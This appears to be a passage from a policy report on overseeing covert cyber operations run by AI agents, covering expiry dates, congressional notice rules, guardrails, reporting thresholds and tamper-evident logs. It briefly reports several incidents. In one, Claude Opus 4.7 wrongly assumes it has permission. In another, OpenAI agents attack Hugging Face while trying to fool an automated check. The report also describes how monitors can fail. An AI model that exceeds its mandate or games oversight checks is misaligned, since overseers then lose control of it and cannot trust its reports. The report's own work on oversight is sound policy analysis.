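A state can limit some of these risks by itself, for example by giving each operation an expiry date. Stuxnet had one, but a security company in Belarus discovered the worm two years before that date, after it had spread far beyond the Iranian plant. An expiry date limits how long an operation can go wrong, but cannot prevent an early mistake. If an AI agent ran the operation, the date would also have to hold even if the agent was still trying to finish its task. The state could enforce it by cutting off the agent's access to the model.

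States can also forbid certain targets, which worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in tests. Such a ban helps less if the agent cannot tell which system it has entered, or if a forbidden system depends on a permitted one.

Agreements on forbidden targets have a mixed record at best. In July 2015, a UN group of experts that included Russia endorsed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. That December, Russian hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. In June 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 types of infrastructure to treat as off limits, but criminals based in Russia continued to attack American hospitals.

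The most promising precedent is a narrower agreement from September 2015, in which the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported a large drop in Chinese intrusions the following year. But the drop had started in 2014, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement may have worked for a while because the United States was also threatening sanctions and each side could watch for intrusions into its own companies.

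### Hotlines and threats

Hotlines let governments explain an incident before the other side responds. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. No evidence emerged that Russia altered votes, but stolen emails kept appearing online, and nobody can show what Russia would have done without the warning.

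A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Anyone calling the other side about an incident involving an agent would have to know what the agent had done and be able to stop it. Payne's games suggest that the other side may not believe the incident was an accident, and proving that it was could expose the rest of the operation.

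Threats might prevent some operations from starting. In Booth and Reddie's games, each player planned an action, heard the other players' threats and could then change the plan. Players were as likely to abandon a planned cyber operation as a conventional attack, though they seldom thought to make threats against cyber operations. This is encouraging, but a threat works only if it reaches whoever is about to act. If an agent is already working inside a foreign network and rarely contacts its operators, a threat may persuade its government to call off the operation, but the government may not be able to stop the agent in time.

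States could also agree to limit the agents themselves. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not address hacking agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that an arms control agreement could not realistically be enforced because no one can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Rivals cannot inspect the instructions of an agent that is kept secret, and even if they could, the agent's operators could change the instructions afterward.

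An agreement to stay out of particular systems would be easier to check. If two states promised not to enter each other's nuclear command networks, each could look for intruders in its own, without needing to know whether a person or an agent had broken in. It might still miss a skilled intruder, and it would have to identify the state responsible for any intrusion it found.

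## How could covert operations run by AI agents be overseen?

Most proposals would require a senior official to approve the use of an AI agent and the agency to promptly notify someone outside it. Congress has not required this. Its defense act for fiscal year 2026 mainly ordered agencies to write policies and testing standards for AI, and some lawmakers proposed stronger rules in 2026. Complete logs could make an agent easier to audit than a team of officers, if an independent reviewer has access to them and time to read them.

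### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, describes the main difficulty in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* as one black box inside another. Classification already hides national security decisions from the public and most legislators, and courts usually defer to the president. AI adds the second black box, because users and even programmers generally cannot see how a system reached its recommendation. Officials may then be unable to explain their own operation, even to someone cleared to hear about it.

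Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even when these officials act in good faith, and that outsiders with different priorities can help to correct both.

Overseers can see part of an AI agent's reasoning because the agent writes its plans and notes in ordinary language. METR used such writing to study the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But an agent's stated reasons can mislead, as Claude's claims that it was in a simulation did. Overseers can therefore learn what an agent did more reliably than why it did it.

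### What overseers can ask now

Three groups already examine secret operations from different positions.

| Overseer | What they can ask now | Why the answer may fall short for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | What did the president or secretary authorize, and what happened? | The authorization may state only a goal, and nobody may have mentioned that software chose the targets. |
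| Inspectors general | Who approved each step, and did they follow the rules? | If the agent chose a step, there is no officer to interview about the choice. |
| Agency lawyers | Is the planned operation lawful? | Under a broad mandate, lawyers must judge acts that the agent has not yet chosen. |

Legal review is difficult even when the plan is clear. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that some treaties and statutes assume a human will make a particular judgment, so a lawyer may not know whether a machine is allowed to make it. Deeks wants lawyers involved earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to use an algorithm and what data the algorithm should use. Lawyers reviewing an agent would also need to read its standing instructions and the list of tools it can use.

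Committees could get more useful answers by asking different questions:

- Which limits does separate software enforce, and which exist only in the agent's instructions?
- Who can stop the agent, and how long would it take?
- Has anyone tested this model on tasks that it could not complete by permitted means?
- What share of the agent's steps did a person see beforehand?

The intelligence committees can already ask these questions, but they first have to know that an operation uses an agent. Deeks explained in a March 2026 lecture that legislators depend on the executive for that information and that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarizes the lecture.

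Deeks therefore also looks to foreign allies and technology companies for oversight, since they sometimes know about secret activities and have some leverage over the government. An ally could, for instance, refuse to share intelligence with an agency whose AI agents had hacked the ally's hospitals. Companies have less leverage than before because NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure no supplier can switch off their AI.

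### A presidential signature for high-risk AI

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed a statute modeled on the covert action law. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that:

- briefly describes the tool and names the agencies that may use it;
- determines that its use is necessary to promote national security;
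- assesses that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
- concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The president would have to notify certain committees shortly after signing and keep them informed about significant failures and changes in how agencies used the tool. A tool would count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk to life, or if its exposure could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. A hacking agent inside a rival's foreign ministry could meet the second test even if it only copied files. The president would therefore have to approve some spying that currently needs no finding.

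The current ban on influencing American politics covers only operations intended to do so. Deeks suggests extending it to uses of AI with "a high likelihood" of having that effect. Officials running an influence agent would then have to consider where its posts might spread as well as their intended audience.

Congress would enforce the statute much as it enforces the covert action law, by objecting in private and withholding money. Deeks expects the president's staff to also set up a group of lawyers from several agencies to review each determination, as past administrations have done for findings. This review might prevent more mistakes than the notice to Congress, because it would happen before the president signed the determination.

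The proposal's main weakness is that it regulates tools rather than the mandates they are given. One determination could cover a hacking agent that agencies then used in hundreds of operations with very different mandates. To control delegation, the president would also have to approve the kinds of goals officers could give the agent and the limits that would apply. Deeks also aims the statute at uses that existing reporting laws do not cover. Lawyers could read that as excluding covert actions and military cyber operations, since Congress already receives reports on both, even though those reports do not have to mention an agent.

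Deeks suggests that Cabinet officials could sign instead if presidential approval proved too slow. But a president could then again claim not to have known.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, goes further by proposing that Congress ban certain government uses of AI by default, then vote on a separate law for each system the president wants to exempt. Employees and suppliers who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe mainly has domestic uses in mind, such as criminal investigations and prosecutions. The idea is harder to apply to covert operations abroad, because a public law describing an agent and its limits would help adversaries recognize the agent. Congress could put the details in a classified annex, but that would remove most of the public debate O'Keefe wants.

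### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues, who proposed separate levels of attribution for NotPetya, also propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber systems. The rule would cover offensive systems that can start operations without a person approving each one and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that the government had recorded who deployed and commanded the system, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The oversight body would eventually publish a redacted summary.

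A government could easily send a notice that looks satisfactory but is false. To discourage this, the oversight body could hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who reviewed the system. Malik and colleagues argue that keeping false testimony consistent over several rounds of questions is harder than writing a false notice, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Political scientists have long argued that legislators prefer waiting for complaints to looking for problems themselves. A dated notice would at least give them something specific to ask about.

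The larger obstacle is that most oversight bodies could not legally receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined six:

| Body | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military cyber operations go to other committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not continuing |
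| Australia's intelligence committee | The law excludes particular past, current and planned operations |
| France's intelligence delegation | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany's oversight panel | It oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India's defense committee | It has no legal right to classified operational briefings |

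By their count, at most one of the six could receive such a notice today. They suggest building on Canada's law, which lets a minister block the review of a current operation. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation ends. In their version, the committee would receive the authorization record within 72 hours, and the minister could delay only the detailed review.

For the United States, they contrast the quarterly briefings on military cyber operations with the 48-hour notice Congress requires after certain military operations to kill or capture particular people. They leave out the 48-hour notice that section 395 already requires for sensitive cyber operations, so the gap is narrower than they claim.

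The 72-hour rule would improve oversight most for operations that officials now report quarterly. It would be weaker than the covert action law, which normally requires notice before an operation starts. If an attack were as short as the one on Taiwan, a committee notified on the third day would have little chance to influence it. The rule also doesn't cover influence campaigns, or spying that puts no civilian infrastructure at risk.

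A government could evade an early version of the rule by never making the internal finding that triggers the notice. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the authorization itself must trigger the duty to give notice.

### Guardrails for private companies

In August 2026, Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposed eight guardrails for companies that use AI in the government's new program of private cyber operations.

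| Guardrail | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials on realistic simulated networks before any operation | The agent may behave differently on a real network. |
| Certification | Senior officials certify that the system is fit for use, and political leaders that its use is appropriate | Officials may certify a product without knowing what mandates it will receive. |
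| Monitoring | Real-time monitoring during tests and operations | An automated monitor may accept the agent's mistaken view of its situation. |
| Shutdown | Trained operators who can constrain or stop the agent | The agent may be out of contact. |
| Logs | Detailed, prompt and tamper-proof records | Nobody independent may have time to read them. |
| Narrow targets | Only targets where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks | Officials who want the program to succeed would weigh both. |
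| Penalties | Stronger penalties for negligence, recklessness and breach of contract | Companies may avoid looking for their own breaches. |
| Reporting | Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits | An agent can hardly exceed limits that are vague. |

Officials could impose most of these through contracts and the program's own procedures, without waiting for Congress. But a future administration could drop them just as easily, and the people running the program would also be the ones enforcing them.

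Reports to Congress would provide some outside pressure. Committees would hear about every certification decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it. Refusals could be especially informative because they would show legislators what the government considered too risky. However, the proposal sends these notices to the defense, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs committees in both houses. That is about ten committees, compared with two for covert action findings.

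### When has an agent changed the operation?

The president must tell the intelligence committees about any significant change to a covert action. An AI agent may revise its plan after almost every step, so reporting each revision would make the important ones hard to find. A better rule would base reporting on a revision's consequences, and someone would have to set the thresholds before the operation began.

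Suppose officials approve an agent to copy trade documents from one foreign ministry for 30 days. The thresholds might look like this:

| Trigger | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent tries to enter an organization that the approval does not name | It stops until an officer decides. If the officer agrees, the committees hear within 48 hours. |
| Effect | It tries to alter, delete or disable anything | It stops, and lawyers check whether the operation now needs a finding. |
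| Spread | It is active on more than 20 machines, or creates more sub-agents than officials approved | It can finish current tasks but cannot enter new machines until a senior official reviews the operation. |
| Duration | It runs past day 30, or loses contact with its operators for 24 hours | Software cuts off its access to the model. |

Rules like these would keep reporting manageable, though the numbers are only illustrative. If the agent took 10,000 actions and officers let it enter four unlisted organizations, the committees would receive four reports about targets. The effect trigger matters most legally, because altering data can turn spying into covert action.

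Separate software should watch for these events, since an agent may wrongly assume it has permission, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. That software could check network addresses against a list and block commands that delete files. It would be worse at recognizing that a ministry's server also held a hospital's appointments, so officials would still need to study a target before approving it.

Officials could also evade thresholds. To avoid the spread trigger, an official could split one operation into five, each on fewer than 20 machines. Counting all of an agency's activity against a country together would prevent this and show leaders how the activity might look to that country. Agents might evade thresholds too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated check, and an agent rewarded for working without interruption might learn to stay just below a limit.

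Replacing the underlying model should also count as a significant change, because the new model might interpret the same mandate and targets differently.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the AI sections of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The act requires the Pentagon to write a security and governance policy for all its AI systems and set up a team to develop standards for testing and assessing models. The Pentagon must also create a committee on advanced AI, which DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described as a panel of senior leaders. The act's intelligence provisions call for standards for testing common uses of AI for qualities including lawfulness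 and accountability. None of the summarized provisions requires an agency to tell Congress that an AI agent is running an operation.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would come closer by creating a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents. An incident would include an AI system operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", even if it did no harm. The program would give investigators timely access to logs and protect people who reported incidents in good faith. But Congress would receive only an annual report on numbers and trends, so legislators might learn, for example, that agents had exceeded their limits 40 times but not where this had happened.

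The same text would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to require audits and human intervention. It would also extend the policies to AI that influences decisions about using force. It does not mention the directive's exclusion of cyberspace capabilities.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, deals more directly with hacking agents. It would classify AI that supports cyber operations as "high-consequence" if the operations are likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. Before such AI entered use, an official at or above the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met requirements for testing, logging, monitoring and shutdown. The bill would therefore require senior review for many hacking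 agents, which the directive does not.

The bill would also require the secretary of defense to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would have to identify the people accountable for the system. Later uses in the same category would not require notice, so if the category were "agents for offensive cyber operations", Congress might receive only one notice for all such operations.

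The bill would require suppliers to report newly discovered behavior such as "unauthorized autonomous action" within seven days, and the secretary would have another seven to tell Congress. A company that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model would mostly report problems it found elsewhere. The bill also applies only to the Pentagon, so it would not cover agents run by the CIA.

Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its annual defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. The AI provisions may differ from the May text, because bills often change between subcommittee and the final vote. The Senate's version stalled on July 14, when a motion to begin debate failed with 50 votes in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*,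 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate version that still had only committee approval.

Both chambers of Congress seem willing to press the Pentagon on other subjects. The Senate's bill, for example, restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress could impose the same restriction if reports on AI agents arrived late. Deeks expects Congress to keep taking small steps on AI unless a major crisis leads to larger ones.

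### What logs can show

All of these proposals depend on records. An ordinary log is easy to alter, just as Poindexter could tear up an inconvenient finding. To make tampering visible, software can give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry then changes its code and every code after it. If an agency sent its latest code to its inspector general each day, the inspector could later check whether anyone had rewritten the log, without having seen any secrets in the meantime.

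This would not prove that the log was complete, because an officer could run a second agent with no logging. An agency could make that harder by routing all its agents' connections through a system that records them and giving the inspector general access to that system.

An inspector could also replay a covert operation from the agent's logs, as Anthropic's researchers replayed the Claude incidents. The inspector could do this many times, which is impossible with a human officer. If the agent usually stopped when the inspector gave it a clearer order, the officer's vague wording was probably part of the cause. The agency would have to keep the exact version of the model and enough records to recreate what the agent had seen.

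The main practical problem is the number of actions to review. At 15 minutes per action, an inspector would need 75 hours to read a random sample of 300 from a log of one million. If 1 percent of the actions in the log broke the rules, the inspector would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3 percent, even though the log would contain around 100 violations. Random checks can therefore find common faults but will probably miss a rare and serious one. Triggers based on target and effect would help inspectors choose which actions to read. Software could also read the whole log, but its assessments might reflect the agent's viewpoint, as those of METR's AI readers often did.

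Auditors could well find it easier to establish what happened in an operation run by AI agents than in one run by people. This depends on what records governments require, since an intelligence service that values deniability may prefer to keep few.

### Delay, leaks and expertise

Critics of stricter oversight can argue that legal review would slow the United States while its rivals act. Deeks herself accepts that the United States and its allies will need to respond to some cyber attacks faster than people can. But most of the proposals would not require anyone to approve each step. Officials could test an agent, set its limits and sign the determination before a crisis, and the 72-hour notice would come after the operation had been authorized. Congress could also allow an emergency exception, as it does for covert action findings. The criticism applies more strongly to O'Keefe's plan,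 because Congress can take months to pass a law. He replies that because AI can act so quickly and at such scale, approval beforehand matters at least as much as review afterwards.

Wider reporting also increases the risk of leaks. Leaking a full log would be particularly damaging because it could reveal an operation's targets, methods and purpose. Malik and colleagues limit this risk by leaving the underlying evidence out of the notice. The agency could also keep the logs on its own premises and let a few cleared inspectors read them there. The risk of leaks makes reporting to ten committees harder to justify than reporting to two. A single committee could receive the sensitive details and share a general description with the others.

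Committees also lack technical staff, so they might not understand even an excellent report. Deeks has proposed a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent experts. O'Keefe suggests a research office within Congress, with separate staff for each party, security clearances and computers on which members could try out a proposed system. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it. O'Keefe concedes that better resources alone are unlikely to revive congressional oversight, since members also have to want to use them.

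### Rivals without oversight

None of these rules would bind China or Russia. Malik and colleagues note that China has no counterpart to the US intelligence committees, so there would be no equivalent body to notify. Deeks doubts that an international agreement could make up for this, because states could hardly check whether others were complying.

A country that restrains its own agents could forgo some operations that a rival would run. But much of the danger from a badly controlled agent falls on the government that uses it. The agent might damage an ally's systems, expose a source or provoke retaliation, whether or not the rival's agents are better controlled. Oversight that catches such problems can be worth having even if no other country adopts it. This argument is strong for testing, logs and the ability to shut an agent down, which also help commanders. It is weaker for rules that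 would stop an effective operation because legislators thought it wrong. A democracy that adopts those rules may have to accept a real disadvantage in return for control over what its government does in secret.
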